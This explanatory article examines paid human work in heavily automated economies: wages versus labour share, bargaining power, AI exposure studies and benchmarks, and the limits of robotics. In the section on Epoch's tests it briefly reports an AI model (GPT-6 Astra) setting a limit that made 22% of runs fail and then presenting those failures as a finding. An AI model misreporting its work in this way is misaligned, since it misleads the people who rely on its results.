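# Human work in heavily automated economies and the bargaining power it gives

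## How do wages, labour's share of income and bargaining power differ?

Residual human labour is the paid work that people still do after machines have taken over most tasks. Economists and philosophers study it because AI systems now do a growing range of office work, and robots may in time do much of the physical work too. They ask what the remaining work would be, how well it would pay, and whether the people who do it could still press demands on those who run production, as a union can when it threatens to strike. Good pay does not guarantee this bargaining power, because people might earn more than any earlier generation and still have almost nothing to withhold.

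A job is a bundle of tasks, each a single activity. In one shift a hospital nurse may write up notes, give out medicines, turn patients in bed and talk with frightened relatives. Automation happens when a machine takes over a task that a person used to do, and it usually reaches a job bit by bit. Software may write the nurse's notes long before any robot can safely turn a patient. The nurses then spend their day differently, or the hospital employs fewer of them, depending on how much nursing it wants to buy.

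Employers often don't use a machine that can do a task because it costs more than a worker. Some robots fold laundry more productively than people do, but cleaners still fold it because the robots are expensive and cleaners' wages are low. Suppose a robot costs $40 for each hour of human work it replaces and a worker costs $20. The employer keeps the worker until the robot's cost drops below $20 or the worker's pay rises above $40. High pay therefore carries a risk, which Nottingham describes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* as an incentive to automate the labour away.

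Some paid human work could outlast the arrival of AGI, meaning AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do. Customers may want a person, or the law may require one. Even if machines are better at everything, they may be more valuable in other uses. That would leave people the work in which they have a comparative advantage, which is the work that takes them away from the least valuable alternatives. How much work would remain, and whether it would pay enough to live on, are separate questions.

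### Pay, share and power

A wage is what a worker receives for a given amount of work, usually an hour. Official statistics often use compensation, which also includes employers' contributions to benefits such as pensions and health insurance. A real wage is adjusted for prices, so it measures what the money buys. The labour share is the fraction of all income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to owners of capital as profit, interest and rent.

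A simple identity connects the two. In the notation of Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, it is

w = λ × (Y / L)

where w is the average wage, λ the labour share, Y total output and L the amount of labour. The wage can rise while λ falls, provided that output per hour grows by a larger proportion. If output per hour doubles and the labour share drops from 60% to 45%, the average wage goes up by half.

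These averages hide a good deal about how individual workers fare. Jared Bernstein points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the labour share could rise because the highest earners did better while low earners fell behind. The average wage can also hide job losses, because it leaves out people with no work.

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose by refusing. It depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side gets without an agreement. For workers this might be savings, unemployment benefit or another job. For an employer it is whatever the business can earn without those workers, less the replacement cost, which is the money and time it needs to do without them. Economists have formal models that predict wages from outside options. But national accounts record only the incomes people received, not what would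 have happened if workers had gone on strike.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units of output a year, sixty workers share 60 units as wages and the owners of capital receive the other 40. Machines then take over most tasks, and output rises to 1,000 units. The same sixty workers now share 90 units, and prices have not changed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
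| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total wages | 60 | 90 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 910 |
| Average wage | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 60% | 9% |

Every worker earns 50% more, but labour's share of income has collapsed because the owners' income has grown almost 23-fold. Automation therefore looks better for workers when measured by pay alone. The rise in pay also depends on all sixty workers keeping their jobs. If total wages of 90 went to only thirty workers, their average wage would be 3.0 and the other thirty people would have no wage.

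Now suppose that all the workers stop. In one version of this economy they are hairdressers, musicians and waiters, and the machines do not depend on them. Customers lose services worth about 90, output falls by 9%, and automated production continues. The owners lose the revenue from those services but also stop paying wages for them, so their income stays at about 910.

In another version, all production depends on one small task that only the workers can do, such as certifying that the power stations are safe to run. When they stop, output falls to zero and the owners lose the whole 910, even though wages and the labour share before the stoppage were the same in both versions. Automation has reduced the workers' share to less than a sixth of what it was, but it has also raised the maximum output that can be lost in a stoppage from 100 units to 1,000.

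The certifiers probably accept 9% because none of them has this bargaining power alone. If another certifier will take the post at the going rate whenever one asks for more, competition keeps pay down, and they can threaten the owners' income of 910 a year only by refusing together. Their bargaining power may also be brief. Suppose the owners can automate the certifying within a month, for a one-off cost of 5. A strike would then cost the owners a month's income, about 76, plus the 5 for automation. The strikers could threaten a single loss of about 81 instead of 910 a year, and they would have no jobs to go back to.

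### Who directs production

The owners in this example are people who would mind losing 910, but that may not be true in every highly automated economy. Under human-directed production, people own the machines and make the effective decisions about them, however few workers they employ. A factory with no workers is still human-directed if its board can decide to close it. Under AI-controlled production, AI systems make the effective decisions instead of human managers or owners.

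Legal ownership does not show whether people or AI systems control production. Shareholders may own a company while AI systems choose its suppliers, set its prices and plan its investments. If no shareholder or manager can in practice overrule those choices, the AI systems control production. The amount of automation does not settle the question either, since AI systems could direct thousands of human couriers, and a single engineer could direct a power station with no other staff.

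In an automated economy under human direction, people can get a share of the output by means other than work. They may own part of the capital, or a government may own some of it for them. Autor and Kausik give the example of Norway, which invests its oil profits in a sovereign wealth fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. They contrast it with other mineral-rich countries, which typically have low labour shares, wide wealth gaps and poor records of democratic freedom. A country with a low labour share can therefore still be broadly prosperous, but this depends on who owns the capital and how the country is governed.

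When AI systems are in control, a strike has force only if those systems need something the strikers supply. Self-sufficient AI systems, which have enough machinery to maintain and expand themselves without human work, would not need anything from strikers. If the systems are not self-sufficient, a strike's force depends on details such as which tasks people still do and how long the systems would take to replace those people.

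### The position in December 2026

In December 2026, people still direct production and do most of the work. AI agents, programs that carry out long sequences of steps on a computer with little supervision, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yet hours worked in the American nonfarm business sector barely changed in the year to the third quarter, rising by 0.2% while output rose by 2.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

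The labour share has moved more. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives the Commerce Department's figure for employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which is all income earned in producing the country's output. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports the same fall as a share of gross domestic product, which adds up spending instead of income and should in principle give the same total.

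In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' official annual series, *Shares of gross domestic income*, compensation rose from 49.5% of gross domestic income in 1929, the first year covered, to a peak of 58.4% in 1970. It then fell to 56.6% in 2000 and 50.9% in 2025, according to the revised figure. If the share for 2026 as a whole is below 50%, it will be the first such year since 1929. Corporate profits rose from 6% of gross domestic income in 1980 to nearly 12% in the third quarter of 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported.

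Small movements in these figures are unreliable because the estimates can change long afterwards. In September 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis lowered its estimate for 2024 from 51.9% to 51.4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a second measure, which excludes farms, government, non-profit institutions and households and so covers about 76% of gross domestic product. It was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau's August estimate for the second quarter was 52.9%, according to GDN Online, but that was before it included the September revisions. The two measures have different coverage, so the gap between 49.6% and 53.0% is not a change over time. Both are at or near their recorded lows.

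Pay rose while labour's share fell. Employees' total compensation rose 4.8% before inflation, from an annual rate of $15.60 trillion in the second quarter of 2025 to $16.35 trillion a year later, according to the St. Louis Fed's *National Income* series. In nonfarm business, real hourly compensation grew by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour grew by 2.1%. This is a mild, real case of what happens in the worked example. Hourly pay before inflation rose by 4.5%, more than output per hour, so labour costs per unit of output rose by 2.4%. Labour's share can have fallen only because the prices businesses charged rose faster than those unit costs.

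A fall in labour's share of income may matter less to workers if their pay is rising. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calls the alarm over the share "vastly misleading". Autor and Kausik go further and argue that a falling share can itself raise wages, because the automation that lowers it also raises output. They estimate that the decline contributed about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their result assumes competitive markets. If firms have instead gained the power to charge customers more or pay workers less, Autor and Kausik expect a falling share to lower wages directly. The effect on wages therefore depends heavily on why the share fell, and economists disagree about the cause.

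Labour's share of income is an imperfect guide to workers' bargaining power. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) treats the share as "a barometer of who has the upper hand" between labour and capital, and Autor and Kausik list weaker unions among the leading explanations for its decline, alongside technology, globalisation, changes in market structure and demographic change. But the share can also rise when workers probably have little bargaining power. Between 1929 and 1932, the share of compensation rose from 49.5% to 52.9%, while the Great Depression put nearly a quarter of the American workforce out of a job. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, finds that in later cycles, too, the share tends to rise in a recession and fall in the recovery.

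Some of the long decline in labour's share of income may come from how statisticians measure it. The economist Brent Neiman mentions rising housing costs, which increase owners' rental income, new accounting rules for software and research, and tax law that encouraged small-business owners to pay themselves in profits. All of these affect the measured share, but Neiman argues that none of them can explain why it also fell outside the United States and among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, where the housing and tax problems are small.

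AI's role is disputed. Knightley of the bank ING told S&P Global (2026) that AI had raised productivity, letting many firms delay or reduce hiring. But Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). The New York Fed economists find that the fall in labour's share since the pandemic resembles those in earlier recoveries, and that it came from industries paying workers a smaller share of their output. Little of it came from activity moving into industries that employ fewer people. However, automation across many industries could also produce that result, and their industry breakdown stops in 2024, before AI agents could do much of what they do now.

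The share of compensation in gross domestic income fell by 7.0 points from 2000 to the third quarter of 2026. Of that fall, 4.9 points had occurred by 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late November of that year, so present-day AI cannot be responsible for most of the decline. The annual figure fell by only another 0.8 of a point by 2025, but the latest quarter is 1.3 points below that. Knightley's account implies a faster fall just as AI agents became useful, but the evidence for one is a single quarter's figure, and rising prices or an ordinary business cycle could also have produced it. Aggregate income figures will not separate these explanations without evidence on which tasks AI can do, and in which jobs.

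## Which tasks do exposure studies say AI can and cannot do?

Exposure measures how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up. Readers often mistake a high exposure score for a forecast that the job will disappear. Economists began to estimate exposure before many people used AI at work, so they relied on judgements about what the technology could do. They can now compare those judgements with records of actual use, tests of AI on paid work and employment figures.

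### How an exposure score is built

The starting point is a list of tasks. American studies mostly use O\*NET, a government database covering about 1,000 occupations. People or an AI model rate each task, and a weighted sum turns the ratings into a score for the occupation. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, applied this method to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For each of 19,265 tasks, they asked whether a model could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. There were three main ratings:

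- E0, no exposure: the model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone would at least halve the time.
- E2, exposure with extra software: a chatbot alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

Eloundou and colleagues usually report a score called β, which is the share of tasks rated E1 plus half the share rated E2. They count E2 tasks at half because companies would first have to invest in the extra software. Tasks that O\*NET lists as core to an occupation get twice the weight of supplemental ones. For a hypothetical nurse with only four tasks, the sum might look like this:

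| Task | Weight | Rating | Adds to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up notes (core) | 2 | E1 | 2 |
| Checking prescriptions against records (core) | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Turning patients in bed (core) | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Drafting supply orders (supplemental) | 1 | E1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 7, so β is 4/7, or 57%. The nurse would save about 36% of the shift, not 57%, if the weights matched the hours each task takes, the hospital bought all the software, and every exposed task then took exactly half as long.

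On the β measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half. A chatbot alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks. With additional software, the figure rose to between 47% and 56%, so most of the exposure depended on products that companies had yet to build or adopt. Exposure tended to rise with pay. No workers in the occupations that need the least preparation had more than half their tasks exposed, compared with 34.5% of workers in the second-highest of O\*NET's five preparation levels.

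These ratings are opinions. Eloundou and colleagues used both human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and the two agreed on direct exposure in 81% of cases. But each rated only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. The human raters knew the models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. Barbers scored fairly high, which Eloundou and colleagues call curious and attribute to the score not accounting for how important each task is to the job.

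Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's earlier *The Future of Employment* (2013) rated whole occupations. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on them to estimate how likely each of 702 occupations was to be automatable. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk. They considered robots and other computer-controlled machines as well as software, which makes their figure hard to compare with later ones.

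### What people use AI for

The *Anthropic Economic Index*, launched in February 2025 by the maker of the Claude models, uses records of AI use instead of ratings. Software matches a large sample of Claude conversations to the O\*NET tasks they most resemble. It also separates automation, where a person hands the task over, from augmentation, where the person works through it with the model. In the first report, 57% of use was augmentation, and software development and writing made up nearly half of all use. About 36% of occupations showed use in at least a quarter of their tasks. That share had risen to 49% by January 2026, partly because Anthropic had pooled the data from several reports. The Index covers only one company's customers, and a conversation about a task does not prove that the model did it well.

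Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, compared these records with the 2023 ratings in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). About 97% of the observed use was on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible, but people used AI for far fewer tasks than the ratings suggested they could. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while observed use of Claude covered only 33%.

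The two methods largely agree about which occupations are least exposed. Eloundou and colleagues found 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including stonemasons, roofers' helpers, dishwashers, short-order cooks, motorcycle mechanics, power-line installers, meat packers and athletes. Massenkoff and McCrory found that about 30% of American workers were in occupations where Claude use was too rare to register, including cooks, dishwashers, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders.

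Studies that include robots rank jobs very differently from studies of language models alone. Frey and Osborne gave short-order cooks a 94% probability of automation. Eloundou and colleagues' scores for exposure to language models are negatively correlated with earlier measures of exposure to robots and of routine manual work, so jobs with little exposure to language models often look vulnerable to physical machines.

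### Tests on paid work

Usage records show what people try to do with AI, but not whether the results would satisfy an employer. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests this for 44 mostly office-based occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's answer with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, they judged answers from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the expert's in just under 48% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 83%.

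Most later results come from a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,932 points on it in June. Fable 5.1 scored 1,853 on a revised version in September, according to the software company Vellum. These points rank models against one another and don't show how often a model matches a professional, so they can't be added to the series from 48% to 83%.

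The Remote Labor Index is much harder for AI because it uses complete freelance commissions, such as an animated advertisement, an architectural plan or a 3D model of a ring. Its 240 projects span 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a median of 11.5 hours of professional work per project. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's version.

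In the first results, published in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard. Fable 5 completed 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November the figure was 41.3%, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement. That is about 99 of the 240 projects, compared with six a year earlier. Other leading models were well behind, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*).

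Some of the early rise came from better test conditions. By July each agent had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours to work, and a second agent to criticise its work. Even so, the three July models made mistakes that a client would catch. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a true rendering of its crude 3D model. An automated judge also greatly overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate, putting it at 17.9% when people had put it at 6.25%.

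AI did not fail most on the projects that took people longest. In the July tests, models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. How long a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it, at least across such varied work.

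In February 2026, Brand and Burnham warned in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on tests like GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not mean AI could automate whole professions. The tasks come with clear instructions and most of the material the worker needs, but an employee often has to find out what the problem is.

Epoch AI, the research institute where Brand and Burnham work, has since run a harder test on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) marked AI against the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average and did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a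 finding about the models it was testing. A colleague would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that both models also fell short of the employee standard. But Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

### Do exposed workers lose their jobs?

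The clearest sign of job losses so far is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. One explanation is that AI can replace what beginners learn from textbooks more easily than what experienced workers learn on the job.

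The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that employment trends are related to how much AI use in an occupation automates tasks, but not to how much it augments them. This is consistent with AI causing some of the decline, but it is only a correlation, and during the same years interest rates also rose sharply and a hiring boom at technology firms ended.

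Other studies find little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of chatbot use in Denmark with official records and found that workers had adopted the tools quickly but their earnings and recorded hours had barely changed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), in its review of this research, also cites European evidence from before generative AI, in which exposure was associated with employment growth, and American evidence that local areas lost jobs as firms adopted AI. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but tentative signs of slower hiring of young people.

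These results can all be right. Early-career workers made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford lab's sample in November 2022. If a fifth of them had lost their jobs and nobody else had, total employment would have fallen by 1.5%. As of May 2026, seven of the lab's twelve indicators of economic transformation showed no evidence that it was happening. Slower hiring also raises unemployment figures less than layoffs do, because some young people stay in education or take other work.

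Call centres have seen a broader decline. Customer service is mostly conversation, which language models handle well, and exposure studies rank it as highly exposed. In May, Fortune (2026) still reported that offshore call centres were growing. Philippine employment in the industry had nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. But in October, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

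The decline began in rich countries. In the United States the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. Employers moving work to cheaper countries could explain an American decline, but not a global one. The global decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, so AI is a likely cause, though other causes are possible. The decline could have happened without many layoffs, because 30% to 45% of American call centre staff leave each year and an employer can shrink quickly by not replacing them.

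### What an exposure score leaves out

Exposure scores leave out cost, which for AI agents depends heavily on reliability. In the July round of the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the professionals' work was worth about $600 on average. Only 15.8% of its attempts succeeded, so each acceptable project could cost as much as $950, plus the time someone spent finding it among the failures. At a success rate of 41.3%, the maximum would fall to about $360 on the same budget. Higher reliability alone can therefore take an agent from more expensive than a person to much cheaper.

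The most capable models are also expensive to run. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes for an average task in a standard set of tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify paying for the model. They criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy, because the value of a top model is concentrated in a few areas such as chip design and cybersecurity.

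Automation can increase employment if demand for the product grows enough. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day until a new tool lets each make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs. If the lower price leads customers to buy several hundred a day, the firm hires more people. Radiology has been closer to the second case. Fortune reports that the number of American radiologists rose by 10% over the past decade, even though the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said the work would no longer need people.

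Two jobs with similar scores can also differ in how many other tasks they contain. Imas expects a long-haul truck driver to be at greater risk than a management consultant, although the consultant is more exposed. The consultant still has clients to talk to and teams to coordinate after AI has done the data analysis. A trucking company that automates driving can save almost the whole wage, so it has more reason to invest. Adding up tasks also assumes each one is independent, which is often wrong.

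Finally, a list of existing tasks cannot include ones that people will start doing because of AI, and it may leave out skills that workers use without describing them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that clients were combining skills in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. A 2023 task list would have missed some of this work. New tasks may not replace all the lost ones, though, and people may not keep them once AI improves.

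### Which low scores will last?

Some low exposure scores reflected only what chatbots could do at the time. In 2023, occupations that relied on science and critical thinking had lower exposure than those that relied on programming and writing. This pattern is already a poor guide to which tasks are difficult for AI. Fable 5.2 has solved two problems in theoretical physics, and a system of about 1,000 agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, as Hinchcliffe reports. Chatbots in 2023 also couldn't operate ordinary office software by themselves, but Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, in Anthropic's table.

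Other obstacles don't depend on AI's ability. The 2023 raters found it hard to rate counselling and decisions where a rule or social norm calls for human judgement or empathy. They had the same trouble with meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before AI could save any time. Better models may weaken those habits, but they won't remove a legal requirement. Athletes' low scores are also likely to last, because spectators pay to watch people compete.

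In 2023, language models could not do most of the work of dishwashers, stonemasons and mechanics because it is physical. That barrier will last only until affordable robots can do the work, and exposure scores for chatbots don't predict when that will happen. Truck drivers may be affected sooner than most, since Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous trucks commercially on some routes.

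## Why is physical work harder to automate than office work?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard can be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy can be hard for machines. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults in intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

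Researchers ran into this problem in the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Moravec recalls in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that programs for pure reasoning did about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 computers could play chess at grandmaster level, but robots still couldn't move the pieces reliably.

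Moravec attributes the difference to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. Because everyone can perceive, people don't notice how difficult it is. Moravec estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic but a million times less capable at perceiving and moving.

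*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) adds that age alone doesn't make a skill hard to automate, because natural selection must also have strongly rewarded doing it well. Strong selection leaves people with similar abilities, so a wide gap between average and outstanding performers suggests that evolution has barely refined the skill. The best mathematicians, for example, may be ten times as productive as typical ones. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

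### Does the paradox predict anything?

Narayanan (2026) objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. AI researchers pay little attention to either kind, because they find the first dull and make no progress on the second. They concentrate on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as football, or the reverse, such as web search. If they look only at those, human and machine difficulty will seem inversely related.

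Narayanan also thinks Moravec's paradox wrongly reassures people that robots won't improve suddenly. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically in about 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec's book came out, so a similar jump in robotics could come with little warning.

The selection argument is weaker against the narrower claim that office work is easier to automate than physical work, because employers pay for both kinds of work regardless of what interests researchers. Erdil's predicted order has also held so far. AI agents now finish long software tasks and have solved problems in theoretical physics, while plumbers face no competition from robots. That order was not hard to predict, though, because chatbots could already write code in 2024. As late as January 2026, Narayanan doubted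 that AI would soon reason well in open-ended fields such as scientific research, and that prediction has done worse than Erdil's.

Evolution may explain why physical work is harder to automate than office work, but how long it stays harder depends on the specific obstacles that robot builders face.

### Data and touch

People have written down much of what they know about law or programming, and language models learned from it. Hardly anyone writes down how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could fully put it into words. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models to control robots, argues that machines struggle with tasks people find easy because data on those tasks is scarce. Developers have to produce much of the missing data themselves, typically by having an operator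 steer a robot through the same 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to imitate the recordings.

Physical Intelligence tested its model on a set of household challenges devised by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a sock inside out. The model had already learned from many other robot tasks, and for most of the new ones it needed less than nine hours of extra data. It succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, while a comparison model without the earlier robot training never succeeded. Training on some physical tasks therefore helps with others, which suggests that the data shortage will ease as robots do more work.

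In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the veteran roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that more data of the usual kind won't be enough to make robots dexterous. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from signals that engineers already knew how to record and process. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch. At the time of the essay, Tesla and Figure were training their humanoid robots on videos of people's hands, which don't record touch or force.

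A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long.

Holson, who works closely with Brooks, had expected several of the household challenges to need force sensing or many-fingered hands, but Physical Intelligence did them with cameras and simple pincers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson as writing, "I was wrong on all those counts." Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that Chris Paxton, an AI and robotics researcher, also disagreed with Brooks's essay. Others argue that robots could make up for poor touch with different sensors, much as self-driving cars supplement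 their cameras with lidar and radar.

As Holson concedes, a robot can do some delicate tasks without touch, but an employer would not accept a 52% success rate. In the match experiment, the woman lit the match with numb fingertips, but slowly and after many failed attempts, which is also how most robots handle small objects. Touch may therefore matter most for speed and reliability, which paid work requires.

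### Hands, reliability and repair

The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks says no one has built jointed fingers with the strength, toughness and working life that industry needs. Better software can't always make up for the limits of the hand. Physical Intelligence's robot could not turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules of the task.

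In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee disagree about how much hardware limits humanoid robots. Cotra, an AI researcher, thinks the robots' control systems hold them back more than their bodies do. If that is right, a software update could make robots already in use much more capable. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the hardware is also far behind the human body.

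Small error rates add up in long tasks. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't notice and correct its errors, will complete a 20-step task only 82% of the time. A machine that handles 1,000 items a day needs help ten times at 99% reliability, but only once at 99.9%. The last improvements in reliability can also be slow and hard to predict. Lee points out that Waymo's driving software handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

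Machines also wear out. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow grinds down. However skilful, it would be useless to most employers. Human bodies heal small injuries and can keep working for decades. Starship's pavement delivery robots are still not widespread, although the company has grown a lot since Lee first saw them six years ago and expected them to be everywhere soon. Lee suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profit margins are part of the reason.

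### What robots do for pay

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed what robots could do without human control as of February. Their evidence shows a wide gap between paid work and demonstrations:

| Task | Best result | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in warehouses | Over 99% reliable, near human speed | Paid work |
| Folding towels for laundries | 99% of over 200,000 towels accepted | Paid work for 10 clients |
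| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | 95% accurate, a quarter of human speed | One-hour demonstration |
| Folding mixed clothes | 95% success on T-shirts, 75% on jeans | Demonstration |
| Cooking pasta or making a salad | No general-purpose robot had done it | None |

The paid work that robots do is simple and repetitive, and the employer can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which picks and stows stock, works in an area without people and signals for help when it can't handle an item. Homes are harder because every kitchen is different and the contents keep moving. Physical Intelligence has shown some success in unfamiliar homes, where one of its models folded 50 items it had not seen before. Another model, trained on data from about 104 homes, could tidy bedrooms and make beds in homes it had not seen, but it often failed on the first attempt. Most other companies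 had not shown that their robots could cope with new places or objects.

Robots that mainly move around have advanced much further than robots that handle things. As Rivière and Denain point out, a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Companies such as Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks in remote mines. Driverless taxis are in wide commercial use, though only in certain areas and sometimes with people monitoring them. They have spread slowly: Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Lee expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless, because the company has to build vehicles and win regulators' approval.

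Humanoid robots are selling quickly, but estimates vary widely. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one research firm's count of 19,100 shipments and Counterpoint's count of more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone above 40,000. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter.

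Few of these humanoid robots replace workers. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the third-quarter growth, according to HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand are actually working. Most of the others were for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in the field, had revenue of just $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and three robots at its main customer.

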